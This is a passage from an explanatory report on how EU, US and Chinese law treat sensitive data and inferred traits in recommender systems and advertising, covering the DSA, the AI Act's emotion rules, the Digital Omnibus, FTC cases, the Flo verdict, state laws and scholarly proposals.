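The regulator's reasoning seems to apply well beyond dating, including to prayer apps such as Muslim Pro. If such an app sent a social network data identifying its users, the network would have to check that they had consented before using the data to choose posts or ads.

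### Separate rules for ads and feeds

The GDPR lets a company use special category data for any legitimate purpose if the user explicitly agrees. Article 26(3) of the DSA, however, bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with such data, even if the user consents. The ban covers social networks and marketplaces but exempts small companies. It also does not apply to a shop that sells only its own stock, because the DSA does not count such a shop as a platform.

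The ban covers ads but not recommended posts, videos or groups. With explicit consent, a platform may therefore use data about someone's depression to choose their videos but not their ads. Meta makes the same distinction in its privacy policy.

The distinction has some logic, because advertisers have stronger reasons than most video makers to exploit an illness, and some people want their feed to reflect their faith or sexuality. But it does little to help Eli, the invented user whose feed filled up with videos about panic attacks. It is also unclear how far the ban applies to ad delivery. If an embedding encodes religion and the platform uses it to predict who will click on an ad, the court's broad reading suggests that this breaches the ban, but no court has ruled on the question.

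For feeds, the DSA mostly relies on disclosure and choice. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main criteria their recommenders use and why some matter more than others. If a service offers several versions of a feed, users must be able to switch easily. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. It does not stop platforms from recording what users of that version watch.

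Amazon argued in court that this duty restricted its freedom of expression. The EU's General Court agreed but found the restriction justified, because Amazon has to offer only one such option and can still recommend products based on profiles. Amazon has appealed, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

The European Commission enforces the DSA's special rules for the largest platforms, and national regulators share in enforcing the rest. In most of the main cases, privacy has been a side issue:

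| Company | Subject | Stage | Link to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Ads aimed at members of particular groups, which could reveal sensitive traits | LinkedIn withdrew the option in June 2024, after questions from the Commission | Direct |
| Meta | Whether users can easily find and keep a feed without profiling | Two Irish investigations, opened in 2026 | Direct |
| Shein | Recommender disclosure and a version without profiling, along with addictive design and illegal products | Commission proceedings, opened in 2026 | Partial |
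| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding of a breach | Indirect |
| TikTok | Researchers' access to data | Preliminary finding of a breach | Indirect, because audits need such data |
| TikTok | Public information about advertisers | Binding commitments | Indirect, for the same reason |
| X | Misleading blue ticks, advertising records, researchers' access | €120 million fine in December 2025 | Indirect |

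The fine against X was the Commission's only final decision under the DSA as of February 2026, according to Peers. The findings against TikTok are preliminary, and TikTok can still contest them. In the finding on addictive design, the Commission names TikTok's highly personalised recommender along with features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. That finding concerns the feed's effects on users, and would matter just as much if TikTok used no sensitive data.

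The Irish investigations deal most directly with profiling. datalawgy reports in *DSA tracker #8* that the regulator will examine whether Facebook and Instagram let people choose and change their feed directly, and whether the design manipulates them away from the version without profiling. Ireland can fine Meta up to 6% of its turnover. A Dutch court had already criticised Meta over this, so the regulator's concerns have some basis. If Meta loses, it will have to improve the switch between feeds, but Article 9 of the GDPR will still determine what data may go into the profiled one.

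### Emotion under the AI Act

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. It defines biometric data as data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. Unlike the GDPR's definition of biometric data, the Act's does not require that the data identify anyone.

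Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it permits them but classes them as high-risk, which brings extra duties, and requires companies to tell people when they are exposed to one. The Act's recitals cite doubts about the science as one reason for the ban, including how poorly these systems work across cultures and individuals. Barrett and colleagues raised similar objections to reading emotions from faces.

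A separate ban on biometric categorisation prohibits companies from using biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include health, so a system that infers illness from a person's face falls outside this ban.

Applied to the kinds of inference that recommenders might make, the rules work out roughly as follows:

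| Example | AI Act |
|---|---|
| An employer's software detects anger in its staff's voices | Banned |
| A platform infers sexual orientation from users' faces to choose ads | Banned |
| A music service infers sadness from a listener's voice | Permitted, with duties including notice |
| An app infers stress from the rhythm of someone's typing | Permitted, with duties including notice |
| A platform infers sadness from the words of a post | Not emotion recognition |
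| A feed infers low mood from clicks and watch time | Not emotion recognition |

The Commission's guidelines on the bans treat a person's typing rhythm as a behavioural characteristic, but not the text they write. Clicks and watch time are closer to text, because they record what someone chose and how long they watched. A feed that responds to a user's sadness without estimating it is even further outside the bans.

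The line makes sense for a law concerned with cameras and microphones, but it fits the risks of recommenders poorly. Spotify's patented idea of detecting sadness in a user's voice would bring duties under the Act even if it hardly worked, while a feed that learned very accurately which videos hold people's attention when they are lonely would not count as emotion recognition.

Other rules may fill part of the gap. The AI Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this is likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a feed that pushed self-harm videos at teenagers, though a violation would be difficult to prove. If a record of low mood counts as health data under the GDPR, the company needs explicit consent whether it inferred the mood from a camera or from watch history.

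### "Directly reveals"

In November 2025 the Commission was preparing the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly reveals" a protected trait. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, a statement such as "I am Muslim" would still have counted, but a visit to a health clinic or a political website no longer would. The change would have reversed most of what the Court of Justice had held on Article 9 since *OT*.

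The Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal on November 19. The next day, Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that Anu Talus, who chairs the EDPB, was "quite relieved".

There is a reasonable case for a narrower definition of special category data. If enough data about anyone can reveal their religion or health, a broad reading covers nearly all personal data, and the strictest rules no longer single out the most sensitive kinds. Liking Britney Spears was one of the clues to sexual orientation in Kosinski and colleagues' experiment, but requiring explicit consent to record a taste in pop music would seem excessive. A broad reading is also hard to comply with, because a company may have to try inferring a trait to find out whether its data reveal it. Under a narrower definition, the GDPR's ordinary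 rules would still protect inferred data.

But the leaked wording would give more protection to someone who writes "I am Muslim" on a public profile, and has usually decided to tell others, than to someone who keeps their faith or sexuality secret. The second person makes no such statement and would depend entirely on the ordinary rules, despite probably needing more protection. Companies would also have a reason to infer traits instead of asking about them, because asking would bring stricter duties. Xandr could have argued that using Grindr does not directly reveal anything, and Facebook could have said the same of its "Homosexuality" label.

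The stronger objection to the broad reading is that Article 9 has too few exceptions for harmless uses. A pharmacy should be able to deliver hay-fever tablets with few formalities. Lawmakers could add an exception for that without allowing data about a gay dating app's users to be shared in advertising auctions.

### What remained in the Omnibus

The published proposal still contained two changes that matter for recommenders. One would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information about a person would not be personal data for a company merely because another company could identify that person. An advertising firm might then have argued that the phone identifiers in its auctions fell outside the GDPR. noyb's *Privacy win* (2026) says big technology companies lobbied for this result.

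The other is a new exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI systems. It would apply if a company does not aim to process special category data but some remains anyway, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note* (2026). An early compromise among the member states, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* analyses, allowed this only if the company tried to avoid collecting such data, removed any it found, and protected what it could not remove without disproportionate effort.

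EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that sensitive data could remain in AI systems under these conditions. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, supports the exception. Supporters have a point, because a company that trains a language model on billions of web pages cannot avoid collecting some people's diagnoses.

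The exception is harder to justify for recommenders. They may well qualify for it, because the AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions "recommendations" among the outputs. A video service could say, perhaps truthfully, that it never aimed to learn Dev's religion, that the pattern is spread across millions of embeddings, and that removing it would take disproportionate effort. The exception would make a company's aims relevant again, after the court held in 2023 that they are not.

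On October 21, 2026, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and allows sensitive data in AI training with new safeguards. Companies could also train AI on personal data under their legitimate interests, but people would have a right to object, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

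Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes first. The Council also rejected the one idea that privacy groups had welcomed, a browser setting that would let people refuse tracking on all websites with a single choice. Germany and France had opposed the setting, warning of harm to European businesses.

The European Parliament has moved more slowly. Tar's *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* (2026) reports that Parliament's negotiators presented a first draft in July 2026. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* describes the draft as more protective than the Commission's proposal. Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online tracking, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position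 in February 2027, and it can't start negotiating the final text with the Council until it does.

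## Rules in the United States and China, and whether sensitive categories can survive inference

The United States has no equivalent of the GDPR. The same fact about someone's health can have strong protection or none, depending on who holds it, what the holder promised and which state the person lives in.

HIPAA, the federal law on patient privacy, binds healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors who handle data for them. If Ana tells her doctor that she has missed a period, the doctor generally can't pass this to an advertiser without her written permission, but HIPAA usually doesn't apply if she enters it in an app she downloaded herself. IAPP's *Can inferred insecurity about physical traits be regulated as sensitive data* notes that inferences about health also fall outside HIPAA, because the law rarely covers the companies that make them.

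### What the Federal Trade Commission can stop

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of this gap. It can act against deceptive practices, such as breaking a privacy promise, and against unfair ones. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Neither test depends on a list of sensitive data, but many of the agency's best-known recent privacy cases have concerned health or location.

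| Company | What the FTC alleged | Main remedy | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodRx (drug discounts) | Uploaded lists of people who had bought particular drugs to Facebook, to target them with ads | $1.5 million penalty; ban on sharing health data for advertising | February 2023 |
| BetterHelp (online therapy) | Shared email addresses and answers about mental health with Facebook and others after promising privacy | $7.8 million for refunds; ban on sharing health data for advertising | March 2023 |
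| X-Mode (data broker) | Sold raw location data that could reveal visits to clinics and places of worship | Ban on selling sensitive location data | January 2024 |
| Gravy Analytics (data broker) | Sold lists of people who had visited healthcare facilities and places of worship | Ban on selling or using sensitive location data, with exceptions | December 2024 |
| Kochava (data broker) | Sold location data that could reveal visits to clinics and churches | Ban on selling sensitive location data without consent | May 2026 |

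The BetterHelp case has the closest link to recommenders. According to the FTC, the company gave Facebook the email addresses of people who had been in therapy so that Facebook could find similar users and show them BetterHelp's ads. The similar users had told BetterHelp nothing about themselves. The order stops BetterHelp from sending such lists, but it does not cover Facebook's own data, which Facebook used to find the similar users.

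Gravy Analytics used geofencing, drawing a virtual boundary around a building and listing the phones that entered it. It also sold lists that linked people to other sensitive characteristics. The FTC (2025) finalized its order against the company in January 2025 by a vote of 5–0. The order makes exceptions for some national security and law enforcement uses, so it would not fully address Muslim Pro users' fear about the military.

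The commissioners disagreed about inferences more than the vote suggests. In a *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2024), Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chair the following month, agreed that selling people's precise location without their consent was unlawful, but argued that the law does not restrict what a company infers from data it acquired lawfully. On this view, the FTC could stop a broker from selling records of visits to a mosque, but could not stop a video service from inferring users' religion from its own viewing records.

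The Kochava settlement fits that view, because it concerns location and consent. Kochava neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Willkie (2026), a law firm. It may sell sensitive location data only if a person has expressly agreed and the data are used to provide a service directly to that person. Consent obtained through a manipulative interface does not count, according to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. The terms are strict, but they bind only one broker and its subsidiary, and the FTC took nearly four years to get them.

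### The Flo verdict against Meta

Private lawsuits can cost companies much more. In the years before 2019, Flo, an app for tracking periods and pregnancy, contained software kits from Meta and Google. New users had to answer a short survey, which began by asking whether they wanted to get pregnant or just track their cycle. The app recorded actions like these as "custom events", and the kits sent them to the two companies. The FTC settled with Flo in 2021 without a fine. According to the FTC, one event was named "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN", so Meta could infer pregnancy from the name without a model.

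On August 1, 2025, a jury unanimously found that Meta had broken California's wiretap law by eavesdropping on or recording users' communications without consent. The *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025), by Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, upheld the verdict. Meta calls the claims false and says its terms forbid app makers from sending it health data, according to MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds*. But Donato had earlier found evidence that could show Meta and Google tried to keep collecting the data after Flo sought to remove their software kits.

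The users' lawyers want $5,000 for each class member. They estimated that up to 1.6 million people could claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025), so the total could reach $8 billion. The court does not appear to have set an amount yet. Google, Flo and the analytics company Flurry settled for $59.5 million in total, and Donato said in October 2026 that he would approve the deal, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

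The users had also sued Flo under California's medical confidentiality law, but Donato told them they seemed to have "an insurmountable problem" because the evidence did not fit that law's definitions of patients, healthcare providers or medical information. Flo settled before he ruled on the claim. The wiretap law worked better because it protects confidential communications whatever they are about.

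More cases will test this approach. In November 2026, a federal judge in California let four groups of Facebook users sue Meta together over trackers on healthcare websites, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*. In October, a New Mexico state judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about its privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The New Mexico case concerned Meta's public statements, so it does not establish which inferences a recommender may make.

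### Four state approaches to inference

California gives people the right to limit how companies use their sensitive data, including data on health, religion, sexual orientation, immigration status and precise location. Once someone uses this right, a company may use the data only for a few purposes, such as providing the service an average customer would expect. The right does not cover sensitive data that a company handles for purposes other than inferring characteristics about a person. TikTok can therefore store a video in which a user discusses a visa, but once the user has objected, it would have more difficulty justifying the use of a model to search such videos for immigrants.

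California also counts inferences as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who request their data are entitled to see such inferences, even those a company generated internally, unless an exception applies. That is more than YouTube provides in its European data files, which list no inferred interests. It is less clear whether an inferred religion also counts as sensitive, because California's definition covers information that "reveals" religious beliefs.

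Colorado's rules address that question directly, and IAPP's *Privacy by proxy* describes them as an early attempt to treat some algorithmic conclusions as sensitive data. A record of someone's web browsing is not automatically sensitive, but it becomes so if a company uses it to build a profile that indicates the person's sexual orientation. Companies generally need consent for such inferences. The exceptions require, among other conditions, that the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and that the company deletes the inference within 24 hours and shares it with nobody.

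Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, covers only health data but defines it broadly. The definition includes location data that suggest someone sought healthcare, and health information that a company infers from non-health data, including by machine learning. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer's "pregnancy prediction score", plainly a reference to Target. A company needs consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service requires, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation to sell it. Unlike most state privacy laws, the Act lets people sue companies that violate it.

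Maryland's law relies less on consent. It took effect in October 2025 and has applied to companies' processing since April 2026. Companies may collect or use sensitive data only if it is "strictly necessary" for a product or service the person requested, and they may not sell it even if the person agrees. These limits would protect people who click "yes" without reading. But a platform could argue that its product is a personalised feed and that any data that improves the ranking is therefore necessary. The better reading is probably that a person's religion isn't strictly necessary to a video service, because the service can recommend videos without it. That reading depends on courts not letting companies define the product to suit themselves.

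### Congress and the state laws

By June 2026, 22 states had general privacy laws. Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama have passed laws that take effect in 2027, and other states have added restrictions on precise location and sensitive inferences, according to *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026). Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy organisation IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of Congress passing a general privacy law by the end of the year was "vanishingly small".

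The main proposal in the House of Representatives is the SECURE Data Act, which Republicans introduced in April. It would require consent for processing sensitive data and let people opt out of targeted ads. It would also override state laws on the same subjects, so businesses would have one set of rules. Residents of states without a privacy law would gain some protection. At a hearing covered in Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), the Democratic congressman Frank Pallone objected that people in Maryland would lose their state's ban on selling sensitive data.

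The Republican congressman Cliff Bentz raised a more basic problem at the same hearing when he said he often scrolls quickly through online policies and clicks "yes" automatically. If lawmakers do that with the policies they are debating, a consent requirement is unlikely to protect other people much better.

### A special law for viewing records

The federal Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 prohibits video providers from disclosing, without consent, what identifiable customers watch. Congress passed it after a video shop in 1987 gave a reporter a list of 146 films rented by Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. The law covers the whole viewing record, so protection doesn't depend on whether a documentary about addiction counts as health data.

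The Video Privacy Protection Act restricts whom a company can tell about its customers' viewing, but not how the company itself uses that information. A streaming service can analyze a subscriber's viewing history and recommend videos about panic attacks, as long as it doesn't tell anyone else what the subscriber watched. The law also lets companies disclose the subject matter of the videos, but not their titles, for direct marketing if customers had a chance to refuse.

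The Supreme Court is now considering who counts as a "consumer" under the law. Michael Salazar signed up for an online newsletter from 247Sports, a Paramount website, and alleges that Paramount disclosed his viewing there to Facebook. Paramount says he is not a consumer. Two appeals courts have held that subscribing to any product from a video provider is enough, while two others require the product itself to include video, according to *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look* (Kunzelman, 2026).

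At the hearing on October 14, 2026, Justice Elena Kagan told Paramount's lawyer that the company could get consent or stop selling people's private information. Justice Samuel Alito asked why so many lower-court judges had rejected Salazar's literal reading. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thinks the justices favour Salazar, but their questions at a hearing do not reliably predict the ruling. The court has not announced a decision.

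Even a win for Salazar would leave a large gap in the law's protection. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court to Decide if Newsletter Subscribers are VPPA "Consumers"* (2026) lists a separate dispute about whether cookie data identify a person under the law. Some courts ask whether an ordinary person could identify the viewer from the data. Most people could not identify Ana from her Facebook user number in a line of code, but Facebook, which receives the data, can do so instantly.

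### China's off switch and deletable tags

China regulates recommenders more directly than the United States does. Rules in force since March 2022 require services to offer either recommendations that do not target personal characteristics or an easy way to turn algorithmic recommendations off, with immediate effect. Users must also be able to select or delete the tags a service uses to target them. The rules forbid systems that encourage addiction, as well as unreasonable price differences based on people's habits.

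The right to delete tags would have helped the Facebook users whose profiles contained "Homosexuality", but it would do little for Dev, whose profile consists of two numbers and no tag. Turning off personalisation to prevent one unwanted inference would protect Dev better, but it would also remove every useful recommendation.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, defines sensitive personal information as data whose leak or illegal use could easily damage someone's dignity, safety or property. Its examples include religious belief, health, biometric data, financial accounts, location tracking and data about children under 14. Companies need a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and separate consent to use such data. Guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee in 2024 adds that companies should consider what ordinary data reveal when combined.

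China's rules protect users against companies far more than against the state. Influential platforms must register their algorithms with the government, and the recommendation rules require services to promote "mainstream values". A platform may need separate consent to use someone's religion, but that requirement does not stop the authorities from demanding the data under other laws.

### How the regimes compare

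The table compares the main lists of sensitive categories. The FTC has no fixed list, and the EU's AI Act has separate rules on inferring emotion from biometric data.

| Regime | Health | Religion | Precise location | Inferred traits | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (GDPR, Article 9) | Yes | Yes | If it reveals a listed trait | Yes, for listed traits | If it counts as health |
| US federal (HIPAA) | If a provider, insurer or contractor holds it | No | Only within patient records | Only within patient records | Only within patient records |
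| California | Yes | Yes | Yes | Personal data; sensitive status unclear | Not listed |
| Colorado | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for listed traits | If it counts as health |
| Washington (health law) | Yes | No | If it suggests seeking healthcare | Yes, for health | If it counts as health |
| Maryland | Yes | Yes | Yes | If they reveal a listed trait | If it counts as health |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes, for tracking | If misuse could easily cause harm | Not named |

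None of these lists includes emotion as a separate category. A feed can therefore respond to a user's loneliness without using any data that the lists clearly cover, unless a regulator decides that loneliness is a mental health matter.

### Solove's case against sensitive categories

Daniel Solove argues that AI inference undermines two common features of privacy law. One is that many laws rely on people reading a notice and deciding what to share. But a customer who agrees to share a list of purchases has not knowingly agreed to reveal a pregnancy that a model could infer from it. In *Beyond PII*, people guessed poorly what a model could infer, which supports this point.

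Solove also criticizes lists of sensitive categories, because he thinks inference makes it "nearly impossible" to decide which data belong on them. If the law ignores inferences, companies can get around the list by inferring sensitive facts from ordinary data. If the law counts them, almost all personal data become sensitive, as they do under the broad European reading.

Suppose an illness affects 2% of a shop's customers, and four ordinary purchases each triple the odds that a customer has it. Assuming for simplicity that the clues are independent, a customer who makes all four purchases has about a 62% chance of having the illness.

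| Purchases made | Chance of illness |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One | 6% |
| Two | 16% |
| Three | 36% |
| Four | 62% |

A law that protected any hint of illness would cover the first purchase, even though 94% of the people who made it are healthy. If the law applied only when the probability of illness exceeded 50%, it would cover nothing until the fourth purchase, and then it would cover all four. Whether a purchase is sensitive depends on what other data the shop has about the customer, so it changes as the customer keeps shopping.

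Some traits are hard to classify. IAPP discusses advertisers who infer that people feel insecure about their looks. The inference may reflect only an interest in cosmetics, or it may suggest depression or body dysmorphia, which would count as health data in many places.

Solove overstates how well companies can make these inferences today, given the weak results from predicting diabetes among Amazon customers and religion from Indian viewing histories. But weak predictions don't make the sensitive categories workable, because even a label that is usually wrong can be profitable or dangerous.

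A better reply is that lawmakers can regulate inference instead of all the data that might allow it. Under Colorado's and Washington's rules, a record of buying unscented lotion is ordinary data until a shop uses it to calculate a pregnancy score. The shop knows when it has built such a score, and a regulator can look for one. So "nearly impossible" is too strong for labels and scores, which companies create on purpose.

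Embeddings are harder for these rules to handle. A rule about deliberate inference probably doesn't cover Dev's case, because the invented video service never decides to infer anyone's religion, while the European court's broad reading may cover every long viewing history. Solove's objection is much stronger for embeddings, and recommenders are among the systems it is most likely to apply to.

### Rules based on harm and use

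*Data Is What Data Does* (Solove, 2024) proposes rules based on harm and risk instead of categories. The same fact can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. A pharmacy needs to know about a customer's diabetes, but an employer could use the same information to reject an applicant. A rule about use would also apply to Eli's feed, because it would depend on whether the recommendations were making Eli worse, not on whether watch time counts as health data.

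The FTC's unfairness test already works somewhat like this. Under it, regulators have to establish a likely injury company by company, often years after the data have spread. Some injuries, such as any caused by the cancer ads on Chris McQueen's phone, are nearly impossible to prove. Companies would also have to assess the risks of their own products, and would have an obvious incentive to find them small.

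Tech Policy Press' *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* suggests regulating a model's ability to make sensitive inferences, partly through mandatory impact assessments. This might catch problems before they hurt anyone. But any capable language model can guess some people's religion, so a rule about ability alone would cover nearly all of them, and regulators would still have to examine how companies use them.

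### A right to reasonable inferences

In 2019 the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences. It would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations and are hard to verify, when companies use them for important decisions. Before making such an inference, a company would have to justify three things:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
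- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
- whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable. Suppose an insurer buys a music service's conclusion that Ben is depressed and raises his premium. If Ben objected, the insurer would have to explain why slow songs are a fair basis for setting a premium and how often the prediction is right. It would probably fail to justify its method, and Ben would not have to prove that he wasn't depressed.

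This proposal addresses bad inferences, which the lists mostly ignore. *The Legal Status of Inferences* (Holder, 2020) points out that no organisation can be completely certain that an inference is true. But accuracy should not be enough, because a reliable way to identify gay men in a country that punishes homosexuality would be worse than an unreliable one. The requirements about acceptable data and purposes are therefore essential, but companies and regulators will disagree most about them.

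The right fits a credit decision or an insurance premium better than a feed, because showing Ben one sad song is not an important decision, though showing Eli a thousand videos about despair may be. If an inference exists only as a pattern in an embedding, the company would also struggle to justify it, and Ben would struggle to challenge it.

### The case for keeping categories

Most of the American cases were easy to classify. GoodRx knew which drugs people had bought, BetterHelp knew who wanted therapy, and Gravy sold lists of people who had visited places of worship. A broker can check coordinates against a list of clinics before selling them, which is much easier than predicting every harm a buyer might cause. Critics are right that the categories have blurred edges, but a rule can be useful for obvious cases even if lawyers argue about borderline ones such as cosmetics and hay-fever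 tablets.

A ban, unlike a consent form, also has to specify which data it covers. Maryland can prohibit the sale of sensitive data only because its law defines the term. EPIC's *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law* argues that consent does not protect people adequately online, and calls for strict limits on collecting and using sensitive data. It adds that many big technology companies already state that they do not sell such data or use it for targeted ads. Companies that make this promise presumably think they can tell which data it covers, but the substitutes that remained on Facebook after 2022 show how much such a promise can fail to cover.

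Categories can also describe the people a law protects instead of the data it restricts. Meta's housing settlement required the company to reduce measured differences by race and sex in who saw the ads, which did not depend on deciding which clicks revealed those traits. Lawmakers could apply the same approach to religion or illness, with tests for whether churchgoers miss job ads or people with depression receive more harmful videos. Such a rule would cover Dev and Eli without anyone having to interpret their embeddings. As with race, someone would first have to collect the sensitive data, perhaps from volunteers.
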